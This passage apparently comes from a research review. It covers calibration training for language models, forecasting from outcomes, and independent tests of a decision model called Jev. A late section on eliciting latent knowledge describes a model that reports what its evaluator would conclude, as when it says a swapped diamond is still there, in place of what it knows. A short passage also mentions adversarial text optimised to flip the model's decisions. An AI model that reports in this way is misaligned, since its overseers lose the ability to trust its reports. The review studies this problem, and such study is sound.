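A model's stated confidence can also be compared with its own behaviour. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, sampled several responses to the same question and used how often they agreed to estimate the model's internal confidence. They call it faithful calibration when the model's stated confidence matches this estimate, so a model that gives the same answer in nine responses out of ten should report about 90 per cent confidence.

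Their reward is mainly for faithfulness, with smaller parts for correctness, ordinary calibration and format. Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF) adds a further step. The model also predicts how faithful its confidence figures are, and responses with above-average faithfulness get extra weight in training if that prediction was accurate. The team trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets. Faithfulness is on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

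| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same rewards without the extra step | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, same rewards without the extra step | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

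RLMF made both models much more faithful. The Brier score compares the models' internal confidence with whether they were right, and Llama's was worse with the extra step than without it. Faithfulness can therefore improve while accuracy about the world gets worse. A model that repeats the same false answer in every sample and reports 100 per cent confidence is perfectly faithful. Faithful calibration would show users how consistently a model gives an answer, but checking whether that confidence is justified requires outcome labels.

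### Learning from events that haven't happened yet

Forecasting is the clearest case of training on facts instead of opinions. The model makes its prediction before anyone knows the answer, and the actual outcome later becomes the label, so the label doesn't depend on which answer a rater prefers.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price works as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. The model read each question with news headlines from before a chosen date, reasoned, and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score of that probability.

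The researchers used 10,000 real questions and, in a larger run, another 100,000 that a program had generated. The model saw them in date order and only once, because in a second pass it would simply have remembered what happened. The 1,265 test questions all had prediction dates after the last training question had been settled:

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (points) |
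|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 8.9 |
| After 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 6.7 |
| After 110,000 questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 6.2 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 9.3 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 4.3 |

Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. Training made a small model score slightly better than o1, then one of the strongest reasoning models, and made it clearly better calibrated. The crowd on Polymarket still beat all the models by a wide margin.

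The experiment also revealed that a proper scoring rule can fail because of the algorithm around it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common choice for training reasoning models, samples several responses to a question and compares their rewards. The standard version then divides the differences by their spread, much like the rescaling that caused problems in Laya. Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance and the model samples forecasts of 0.9 and 1:

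| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.9 | Reward for 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 90% | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 in favour of 1 |
| It doesn't | 10% | −0.81 | −1 | 0.19 in favour of 0.9 |

The honest forecast scores better on average, since 0.1 × 0.19 is more than 0.9 × 0.01. Dividing by the spread makes both differences the same size, so the forecast of 1, which scores better nine times out of ten, comes out ahead on average and training pushes the model towards certainty. With standard GRPO, 39 per cent of the trained model's forecasts were below 10 or above 90 per cent, and many were exactly 0 or 100 per cent. Without the division, the share was 8 per cent, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The team then penalised such text, which made gibberish less common but did not eliminate it. Damani and colleagues followed this example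 by leaving out the division when they trained with RLCR.

Later projects have extended the approach. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports better accuracy and calibration on questions from Metaculus, an independent forecasting site, and better forecasts than a much larger model of the same generation. In *FutureWorld* (2026), the model searches for information about open questions and receives its reward when they resolve. Its forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions improved over eight consecutive days of training.

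*Do Your Own Research* (2026) also trains a model to search before it forecasts. Its questions had market prices between 10 and 90 per cent at the prediction date, which excludes events that the crowd considered practically settled, and all the prediction dates fell after the underlying model's release. During training, the model couldn't use tools that show market prices, so it could earn reward only through its own research and prior knowledge. Rewarding outcomes teaches a model to give other people's opinions as much weight as their record deserves, and Polymarket's prices were better than any model's forecasts in the study by Turtel and colleagues. A model that could see market prices could therefore have earned reward by copying them.

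Real outcomes also arrive slowly and give a noisy training signal. If a model gives an event a 10 per cent chance and the event happens, the reward is low, although the forecast may have been as good as possible. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), warns that rewarding a single outcome can lead to reasoning that rationalises it. Developers can instead reward agreement with market prices, which gives a steadier signal but introduces the market's biases and makes human opinion the training target again.

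### Which kinds of training did these studies compare?

Almost none of these studies tests a calibration reward against RLHF. They mostly ask whether it improves on RLVR or on the model they started with:

| Study | Starting models | Main comparisons | RLHF among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Qwen3-8B | RLVR, separate confidence models | No |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen and Gemma models, 2 to 4 billion parameters | Reward for correctness only | No |
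| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct and others | Original model, probe | Modified versions only |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | RLVR | No |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | Cross-entropy, RLVR | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 models | Same rewards without metacognitive feedback | No |
| Turtel and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Original model, o1, market prices | No |

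The nearest exception is *Rewarding Doubt*, in which Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared their method with the two versions of RLHF that Leng and colleagues designed to reduce overconfidence. On TriviaQA, the RLHF versions had calibration errors of 32.6 and 36.1 points, compared with 2.3 for Rewarding Doubt. But they were also less accurate, at 57 and 53 per cent compared with 63, so the models were giving different answers as well as different confidence figures. The comparison did not include an ordinary RLHF model. Leng and colleagues did include one in their own experiments, but both their rewards came from preferences, with no outcome labels.

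Some starting models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been trained on human preferences. A calibration reward cut Llama's error from 34.6 to 2.3 points, so it can correct overconfidence in a preference-trained model, though the preferences may not have caused that overconfidence. Qwen2.5-7B had no preference training when Damani and colleagues first tested it, yet its stated confidence on HotpotQA was off by 53 points.

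## How well do Jev's probabilities hold up in independent tests?

On ordinary classification questions, Jev's probabilities are often within a few percentage points of its accuracy. They are less reliable when the input lacks the information needed to answer, and renaming or reordering the options can change the answer. Outside researchers found most of this within weeks of the launch. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed 28 papers posted between 19 and 24 September, 22 of which tested Jev. TypeSafe's evaluations compare Jev with the average answer of two larger models, so these papers were the first to check its probabilities against known correct answers.

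### Calibration on public datasets

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, reported in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. They sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets, which cost less than $10, using one fixed template per dataset and no worked examples. They gave the same requests to two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and recorded the probability each gave to every option's code as its next word. All three models answered without writing any reasoning first.

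Jev was more accurate than Qwen on 27 of the datasets and more accurate than Gemma on all 37. The table gives the calibration errors in percentage points:

| Type of question | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, all answers from 22 datasets pooled | 2.8 | 6.3 | 20.8 |
| Single yes/no question, 8 datasets | 5.2 | 11.3 | 12.3 |
| Many yes/no questions about one text | 16.8 | 11.9 | 16.1 |
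| Average over 33 datasets, each counted equally | 7.4 | 7.5 | 18.4 |

The first row somewhat overstates Jev's lead over Qwen, because three large datasets supply 63 per cent of the answers and Qwen did badly on the big multilingual ones. When every dataset counts equally, Jev and Qwen are practically tied. Jev's error on Choice questions was at most 3 points for half of the datasets, but it reached 16.5 points on a test mostly in African languages and 28 points on one about emotions. The emotion labels came from hashtags, so some of that error may be due to wrong labels.

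The third row covers requests such as asking whether each of 28 emotions is present in a comment. Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 21 per cent, but only 4 per cent of the labels applied. Deußer and colleagues explain that Jev answers each question separately, so it can't use the fact that a comment usually expresses only one or two emotions. Jev still ranked the labels well. On a dataset of unfair contract terms, choosing new thresholds from 1,000 labelled examples raised Jev's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.50 to 0.75.

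Jev was weaker at rating text that other models had written. Its scores for the similarity of two sentences correlated with human ratings at 0.89, but its scores for the helpfulness and correctness of chatbot responses correlated at only 0.40 and 0.37. Qwen did slightly better than Jev on most such scales.

Memorisation may explain some of Jev's success on public datasets. TypeSafe lists arithmetic as one of Jev's weaknesses, yet on MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, Jev got 94.3 per cent of the calculation-heavy questions right and 91.3 per cent of the others. Both open models did clearly worse on the calculation questions. Reordering the options didn't lower Jev's accuracy, so it hadn't simply memorised the answer letters. But the researchers couldn't rule out that Jev had seen the questions and answers together in training. If it had, good calibration on MMLU would be poor evidence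 of good calibration on new questions.

### Overconfident on bank messages, underconfident on crash reports

One of the 37 datasets, Banking77, contains customers' messages to a bank, which Jev had to sort into 77 categories. Islam ran a separate test on 1,232 of these messages. In both tests, accuracy was just under 80 per cent and the calibration error was nearly 9 points.

In Islam's results, Jev reported complete certainty for 41 per cent of the messages and was right about 97.5 per cent of those. Its probabilities were less reliable in the middle of the scale, where answers it rated between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44 per cent of the time. A company that wanted 95 per cent accuracy could still have let software handle nearly 60 per cent of the messages if it had chosen the threshold from its own labelled examples instead of setting it at 0.95.

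For 6.2 per cent of the messages, Jev gave the correct category a probability of 0. This may be due to rounding, since Jev reports only two decimals, but a program that falls back on Jev's second choice still couldn't find the correct category for these messages.

Temperature scaling with a constant fitted on 50 labelled messages reduced the typical error on the remaining messages from 9.2 to 5.9 points. Fitting the constant on 400 messages gave hardly any further improvement.

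The same correction would have made Jev's calibration worse in another test. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) had Jev extract facts from Texas police reports on road crashes. According to Islam's summary, Jev's probabilities weren't extreme enough on these reports, whereas they were too extreme on the bank messages. Recalibrating on labelled reports cut the error from 2.3 points to 0.7. Developers therefore need labels from their own task to know even which direction to correct in.

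### Comparing Jev with a perfectly calibrated model

A calibration error above zero doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 25 answers a probability of 80 per cent, it will get 20 right on average, but it could easily get 18 or 22. Either result would produce a measured gap of 8 points.

*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by simulating a perfectly calibrated model that reports the same confidence figures as the real one, then dividing the real model's error by the simulated model's. For a perfectly calibrated model, this ratio averages 1 but can reach about 1.5 by chance.

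Their benchmark also avoids the problem of memorised questions. A program writes each item and works out the correct answer from a rule stated in the question. To set a support ticket's priority, for example, Jev has to give 0 to 2 points for urgency, add one if the customer is angry and one if the customer has a gold or enterprise account, and stop at 4. These are Jev's results on 500 items per question:

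| Question | Median accuracy | Range across wordings | Calibration error relative to a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket priority | 87.4% | 70.8–94.6% | 2.2 |
| Urgency of an email | 100% | 100% | 1.9 |
| Is the email a phishing attack? | 98.4% | 98.4–99.8% | 4.3 |
| Type of attack | 100% | 98.4–100% | 1.8 |

Jev was underconfident on all four. If a model gets every question right, its confidence can only be too low, and the ratio of 1.9 for email urgency corresponds to a tiny absolute error. Gemma 4 31B, a general language model restricted to the same options, had a ratio of 25 on ticket priority because it was badly overconfident.

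Slight underconfidence can still cause many false alarms, however. Suppose missing a phishing attack is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Software should then flag any email with a phishing probability above 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. Jev gave almost every legitimate email a higher probability than that, so this rule would have flagged 498 of the 500 emails, about half of which were harmless. Choosing whichever answer Jev rated more likely would have classified about 98 per cent of the emails correctly.

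The range in the first row comes from stating the same priority rule in different words. None of these versions was meant to mislead, but Jev's accuracy varied by 24 points across them, more than any other decision model's in the test. Reversing the question also lowered Jev's accuracy in some cases. Replacing the phishing question with "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" lowered it by 23 points.

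### Questions without enough information

Jev did poorly when the available information didn't determine the answer, which is when calibration matters most. In one version of the priority test, Sharma and colleagues deleted the customer's account type, which left two priority levels equally plausible. A calibrated model would have given each about 50 per cent. Jev gave an average of 89 per cent to the level it rated more likely, while the two larger of three open models called Kev split the probability more evenly.

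The team also removed the correct department from the list of options for 54 tickets. Jev's average confidence on these was 89 per cent, compared with 99 per cent on tickets that still had a right answer. When the team added "none of the above" as an option, Jev chose it only 56 per cent of the time, compared with at least 93 per cent for the Kev models.

In a stress test that Islam quotes from GitHub, Jev predicted a 1 for each of 400 rolls of a fair die, with an average probability of 83 per cent. A 1 came up in 19 per cent of the rolls.

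Deußer and colleagues found a similar contrast when they had Jev play games. In blackjack, where the best move follows from the visible cards, Jev was right in 99.9 per cent of the decisions to which it gave a probability of at least 90 per cent. In a game about crossing slippery ice, where the player has to work out where a slip might lead, Jev's average probability was 70 per cent for good moves and 69 per cent for bad ones.

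Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets the best average score by answering with an even split on the tickets and one sixth on the die. If RLCD uses such a rule, Jev may have seen too few training questions without a knowable answer to learn this.

### Reordering the options

The order in which a developer lists the options doesn't indicate which one is correct. Song and colleagues tested whether this order affects the answer, using 1,700 difficult questions on academic subjects and law. Each model answered every question with the options in eight orders. For comparison, it also answered every question eight times with the options in their original order, because Jev sometimes gives different answers to identical requests.

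Jev's accuracy stayed near 50 per cent and varied by less than 2 points between orders, which looks stable. But reversing the list made Jev 1.14, a newer version, lose 113 correct answers and gain 120 others. The table shows how many of the answers that were right at first became wrong at least once:

| Model | Original order repeated | Eight different orders |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 and 1.14 | 9% | 27–28% |
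| Twelve open decision models | 0–1% | 23–64% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42% | 48% |

The two lowest-ranked chat models gave inconsistent answers even when nothing changed. Jev and its imitations were much more consistent, though partly because they kept reacting to the same arrangement in the same way. Four other chat models, including GPT-6.1-sol, lost only 11 to 24 per cent of their right answers across the eight orders. They could reason briefly before answering, so their advantage may not come from their training.

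Jev's correct answers were least stable on hard questions. On the hardest third of the academic questions, more than half of its initially correct answers became wrong in at least one other order of the options. The MMLU accuracy reported above stayed the same when the options were moved, but individual answers may still have changed.

### Attaching "yes" to the wrong definition

Each option in a request to Jev can have a short name and a definition. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the name or the definition determines the answer. One of their questions was whether a record of an AI agent's work needed human review. Normally "yes" came with the definition "A human should inspect this run" and "no" with "No human attention is warranted." The researchers then swapped the names and left everything else unchanged. A model that follows the definitions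 should now return the other name.

On 1,200 questions, swapping the names "yes" and "no" changed which definition Jev chose 32.5 per cent of the time. Swapping the names 0 and 1 changed only 2.1 per cent of its decisions, and swapping random strings such as "xg6a6" changed about as few. Up to 1.3 per cent of decisions changed when the researchers repeated a request without swapping anything. So most of the changes came from the ordinary meaning of "yes" and "no".

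The swap also cut Jev's balanced accuracy from 71.3 to 51.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that guessing would score. A different threshold would not have fixed this, because Jev had become much worse at giving positive cases higher probabilities than negative ones.

The open model Laya changed more of its decisions, 76.9 per cent. It is also the clearer example of a model not trained to please raters. Its developers built it on ModernBERT, which learned by filling in missing words, and then trained it on labelled decisions without RLHF. It is unknown whether ratings played any part in Jev's training.

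In both sycophancy and this error, the model gives weight to a cue that isn't evidence. RLHF raters may reward the cue directly, but a model trained on outcome labels can also keep relying on it because doing so is usually harmless. If "yes" always accompanies the affirmative definition in training, a model that uses only the names gets as much reward as one that uses the definitions, even with perfect labels and a proper scoring rule. Sun and colleagues suggest randomising the names during training, which would remove that shortcut, but they didn't test it.

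For some open models, the cause was what the software passes to the model rather than the training. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, compared Laya with VON, another open model built on ModernBERT. VON gave identical probabilities whatever the options were called. They found in the code that VON's software passes only each option's definition to the model, while Laya's passes both the name and the definition.

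Azizi and colleagues eliminated the effect in Laya by removing the names from its input. When they added names to VON's input, its accuracy fell from 85 to 23 per cent on questions where a name contradicted its definition. They changed no weights in either model. Jev's code is closed, so they couldn't check whether removing the names would fix it too. A developer can work around the problem by calling the options A and B, provided the definitions contain everything the model needs.

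### Human-like biases and irrelevant details

Psychologists have long used small changes in wording to reveal biases in human judgement. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, repeated several of these experiments with Jev and collected 41,500 responses. They used the original versions, which Jev may have seen in training, along with edited ones. In most of the tests, Jev's answers were steadier than its probabilities:

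| Irrelevant change | Effect on Jev's answers | Effect on its probabilities or estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains | Chose the safe option in 1,985 of 2,000 responses | Risky option rose 34 points in the original, fell 11 in the edited version |
| Mentioning money already spent on a bad project | Refused to invest in all 2,000 responses | Investing rose from 0–1% to 6–9% |
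| Reversing two safety programmes (edited version) | Chose the one preventing more harm 99.6% or 65.6% of the time | That programme fell from 67% to 53% |
| Mentioning a dice total of 12 instead of 2 before a shoplifting case | Not applicable | Suggested sentence rose from 6.3 to 6.8 months |
| Changing a car buyer's name, ethnicity or gender | Not applicable | Average prices within about $20 of each other, on a scale spanning $2,145 |

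Some of these effects are small compared with those in people. In the original sentencing experiment, legal professionals gave sentences 2.5 months longer after a dice total of 9 than after a total of 3. For Jev, the difference was 0.3 months. But framing had a large effect on Jev's probabilities, which can change what software does. If a program acts without human review only when Jev's probability is above 80 per cent, it will send a case to a person when the probability falls from 83 to 77 per cent, even though Jev's answer stays the same.

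Jev's most serious failure was on conjunctions. A person can't be more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job at all, because anyone for whom both are true has the job. Jev answered the well-known version of this problem correctly in all 500 responses, but it got the edited version wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95 per cent.

To see which result was typical, the team wrote 30 more scenarios and collected another 15,000 responses. Jev was wrong 54 per cent of the time. It always failed on nine scenarios and always succeeded on eleven, and on two it went from always wrong to always right when the team swapped the options. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests Jev on logically related questions and, according to Azizi and colleagues' summary, also finds probabilities that break the rules of probability. Jev's probabilities can therefore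 be nearly right on average across a dataset and still contradict one another.

Irrelevant text does more harm when it is designed to mislead. Tang and Zheng describe an experiment in which Xu added passages that left the correct answer unchanged. A neutral addition changed 2.2 per cent of Jev's correct decisions, and a single addition written to favour a specific wrong option changed 16.9 per cent. Additions that Xu optimised against the model changed 61.4 per cent.

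### An audit of open decision models

Decision models can also resist misleading cues better than a chatbot. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested five open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. One test used pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but where the second doesn't follow from the first, to catch models that judge by word overlap. The four larger decision models had calibration errors of 3 to 9 points. The chat model Gemma4-8B had an error of 14 points when Delaunay used its next-word probabilities, and 38 when it wrote out its answer and confidence.

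Developers often send several questions in one request to save time. In another test, adding a second question changed 12 to 22 per cent of the smallest model's yes/no answers, but at most 0.2 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model from the same series. Sharma and colleagues found that extra questions had little effect on Jev either.

Delaunay also found that the separate "confidence" figure is only a formula applied to the probabilities. In one medical example, a model gave three levels of urgency probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 and reported a confidence of 0.632. Jev's documented formula uses only the highest probability, p, and the number of options, K:

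confidence = (K × p − 1) / (K − 1)

For the same three probabilities, it gives (3 × 0.896 − 1)/2 = 0.844. Neither figure estimates how often such answers are right, so a developer who wants to keep errors below a certain rate should start from the probabilities and check them against labelled cases.

All five decision models in the audit started from Qwen3.5, while the chat model they beat was a Gemma model. Their better calibration could therefore come from the starting model, the additional training or the way they return answers.

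### Why the tests can't credit or blame RLCD

The same difficulty applies to Jev on a larger scale. Tang and Zheng conclude that public evidence can't separate the effects of its size, training data, architecture and RLCD. Isolating RLCD would require a second Jev that differed only in its training objective, such as one trained with cross-entropy on the same examples. No such model is available. Comparing Jev 1.13 with 1.14 wouldn't help unless TypeSafe disclosed what it changed.

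Jev's good results on Choice questions are consistent with a successful calibration reward, but also with a large model, well-chosen training data or earlier exposure to the test questions. Qwen, which isn't a dedicated decision model, matched Jev's average calibration across datasets. On StartLux's benchmark, models trained with cross-entropy and temperature scaling were better calibrated than Jev. So RLCD isn't necessary for calibration at this level, though it may still have produced Jev's calibration.

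The failures are just as hard to attribute to RLCD. The order of the options affects chat models as well as decision models. Azizi and colleagues found that when an ordinary language model chose among the same options, their names influenced it at least as strongly as they influenced the decision models, and they removed this effect in Laya without retraining. Without RLCD, Jev might have been either more or less sensitive to wording.

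## Is a calibrated model a truthful model?

A calibrated model is not necessarily truthful. Its predictions may be perfectly calibrated but carry almost no information, or they may be calibrated to labels that are wrong. A proper scoring rule largely solves the first problem but not the second. So even proof that RLCD produced Jev's calibration would not show that RLCD had aligned Jev with truth.

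### Calibration without knowledge

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, and the right answer is yes for half of them. A clue in each question places it in one of two equal groups. The answer is yes for 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. A model that ignores the clue and always reports a 0.5 probability of yes is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that uses the clue and reports 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the second.

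The model that always reports 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, while the model that uses the clue has a better score of 0.09. These scores count only the squared error for "yes", which is half the two-option total used earlier. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses the same numbers to show that a perfectly calibrated model can still lose a lot of information, in this case 0.16, the difference between the two scores.

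The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula in 1973 that shows where the difference comes from:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the terms, sort the answers by stated probability:

- Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the answer was yes. Despite the name, lower is better, and a calibrated model scores zero.
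- Resolution is the average squared distance between the yes rate at each stated probability and the overall yes rate. It is high when the model separates likely cases from unlikely ones.
- Uncertainty is the overall yes rate multiplied by the overall no rate. It depends only on the questions.

Two more models, which also use the clue, make the terms easier to see:

| Model's reports | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
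|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 1 or 0 (overconfident) | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 (the wrong way round) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

The overconfident model is miscalibrated but far more informative than the one that always reports 0.5. The model with reversed answers is informative too, because a developer who noticed the reversal could swap its probabilities and get a score of 0.09. No such correction would help the model that always reports 0.5. The forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but can't improve resolution.

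Calibration rewards are less vulnerable to this problem than calibration error, because a proper scoring rule also rewards resolution. The 2008 paper *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* extends Murphy's result to every strictly proper score. In the example, a model that detected the clue and still reported 0.5 would lose 0.16 per question. But a reward can't supply information the model lacks, so without the clue, reporting 0.5 is the best it can do.

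Tests of Jev also show that better calibration doesn't always come with more knowledge. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared Jev with 19 language models on tasks such as identifying a writer's stance. Jev was better calibrated than 16 of them, which stated their confidence in words. But the best language model labelled the texts more accurately on 14 of the 15 main tasks, and Jev's median deficit was 11.6 F1 points. Comparing Jev with the best of 19 models on each task is a demanding test, but a user who wanted correct labels would still often have done better with a different model.

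### The label decides what counts as true

A model trained with a proper scoring rule learns to predict its outcome labels, so the meaning of its probabilities depends on where those labels come from:

| Source of the label | What a calibrated 80 per cent means | How the label can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An event | The event goes on record in 80 per cent of such cases | The record is incomplete or false |
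| A program | 80 per cent of such answers pass the check | The check misses some errors |
| An expert | The expert would agree 80 per cent of the time | Experts share a blind spot |
| Crowd annotators | About four in five annotators would choose this answer | A misconception is popular |
| Another AI model | The other model would choose this answer 80 per cent of the time | The other model's errors carry over |

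Annotators can agree on wrong labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used five human annotators for a task that language models do much better than humans. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60 per cent accurate. A model that learned to predict these labels perfectly would be almost certain of every answer and calibrated against the annotators, yet wrong 40 per cent of the time. The paper's own method, which needs no human labels, reached 80 per cent accuracy, the same as training on the correct answers.

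A label can also follow a convention that the question doesn't convey. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, Jev did worst at rating empathy in conversations between people offering each other support. When it reported at least 90 per cent confidence, it was right 38 per cent of the time, about what it would have achieved by always choosing the most common label. The language models all had lower F1 scores than random guessing. But a much older and smaller model, trained on examples of these labels, had scored 71.6 in an earlier study, more than twice the best 2026 model's score.

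The labels therefore follow a pattern that a model can learn from examples but apparently not from the instructions. Training Jev on these labels with a calibration reward would probably make its probabilities match that pattern, whether or not the pattern captures empathy. Ibrahim and Zaki make a similar point about their own results. They measured calibration against one agreed label per text, although trained annotators disagree about the underlying concepts.

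Supporters of calibration rewards can reply that imperfect labels can still be better than ratings. A developer can pay for careful checking or wait until the facts are known. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the full set of tests was far more thorough than the hurried judges' checks. This reply works for any question that somebody can eventually check, but it is much less convincing for questions that are too hard for the people or programs doing the checking.

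### Predicting the evaluator instead of the facts

AI alignment researchers have studied that case as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is how to get a model to report information it has learned when its developers can't check the report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show. The developers train another part, the reporter, on cases in which people are confident of the answer, so that it can answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

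A reporter could do well in this training either as a "direct translator", which reports what the AI has worked out about the vault, or as a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

Any labelling mistake during training favours the human simulator. Suppose an engineer checks 1,000 pieces of code and marks 50 faulty ones as correct, always overlooking the same kind of bug. A model that spots every bug and reports the truth with certainty has an average Brier score of 0.05 against these labels. A model that predicts the engineer's verdicts with certainty scores 0, which is the best possible score. Because the scoring rule is proper, it rewards the model for predicting the labels it is trained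 on, including the mistaken ones.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version. They distinguish a truthful answer, which is true, from an honest one, which is the answer the model considers most probable. If an evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally in all conditions will reproduce the evaluator's judgements instead of answering honestly. Even if all the training labels are correct, the risk remains when the evaluator would make mistakes on other questions, because honest answers and predictions of the evaluator's judgements earn the same reward in training, and the model may learn to give either.

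Labels taken from events don't fully avoid this problem. The part of the vault AI that predicts the camera learns from real footage, not human ratings, and could be perfectly calibrated about what the camera will show. If somebody tampered with the camera so that it showed a safe diamond, the AI would correctly predict that picture, whether or not the diamond was still there. A forecasting model trained on recorded outcomes likewise learns to predict what gets recorded, which can differ from what happened.

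Friedl and colleagues' result for perfect labels means that training isn't certain to succeed, though it still could. The result applies to training that favors neither of two models that perform equally well, and real training may favor one. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible at first sight that a model would learn to report its own understanding, since it already needs that understanding to make predictions.

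Experiments give this hope mixed support. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of Llama models using only simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probe scored safe sequences of computer commands higher than malicious ones 87 per cent of the time with the 70-billion-parameter model, and 67 per cent of the time with the 8-billion-parameter model.

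Another of their tests used politicians' statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. So a method meant to find truth inside a model can find a more prominent feature instead, and without correct labels nobody would notice.

Other proposals change what the model learns from its labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and later asking for the judgement of an ideal evaluator. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero, proposes attributing every claim in the training text to its source. A thousand web pages stating that the Earth is flat would then teach the model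 about the people who wrote them, and the model would have to infer the shape of the Earth from all the evidence. Both approaches rely on the model extrapolating correctly from flawed sources to the truth, which is hardest to check on questions people can't answer themselves.

### When annotators disagree

People disagree on some questions without anyone having made a mistake. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song et al., 2026) uses Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône* as an example. Suppose a model predicts that a viewer is equally likely to feel contentment or sadness. It could be that half the viewers see a peaceful river and feel content while the other half think of a distant home and feel sad, or that every viewer is torn. The prediction is calibrated in both cases, but finding out how a particular viewer sees the painting helps only in the first. In the second, more evidence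 might help.

Ordinary calibration rewards can't distinguish these cases, because they score one prediction against one person's choice at a time. On average, the score depends only on how often people choose each answer, so even with a proper scoring rule, the model learns only the overall split.

Li and colleagues' alternative, Belief-Grouped Policy Optimization (BGPO), has the model write a list of up to four beliefs that people might hold. The model estimates how common each belief is and predicts how the people who hold it would answer. During training, Bayes' rule determines how much each observed choice should count towards each belief. Suppose the two views of the painting are equally common, and 90 per cent of the viewers who think of home choose sadness, compared with 10 per cent of the others. A viewer who chose sadness then has a 90 per cent chance of being one of those who think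 of home:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The prediction for that belief gets 90 per cent of the credit or blame for this choice, and the other prediction gets 10 per cent.

The team tested BGPO on two collections of opinion surveys and one of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. The table shows how far each model's predictions were from people's actual choices, using a measure that is zero for a perfect match. All the models except Jev started from Qwen3.5-4B:

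| Model or training | US opinions | Opinions across countries | Chatbot safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.118 | 0.173 | 0.096 |
| Qwen before training | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.038 |
| 0-or-1 reward | 0.182 | 0.225 | 0.129 |
| Log-score reward | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.028 |
| BGPO | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.010 |

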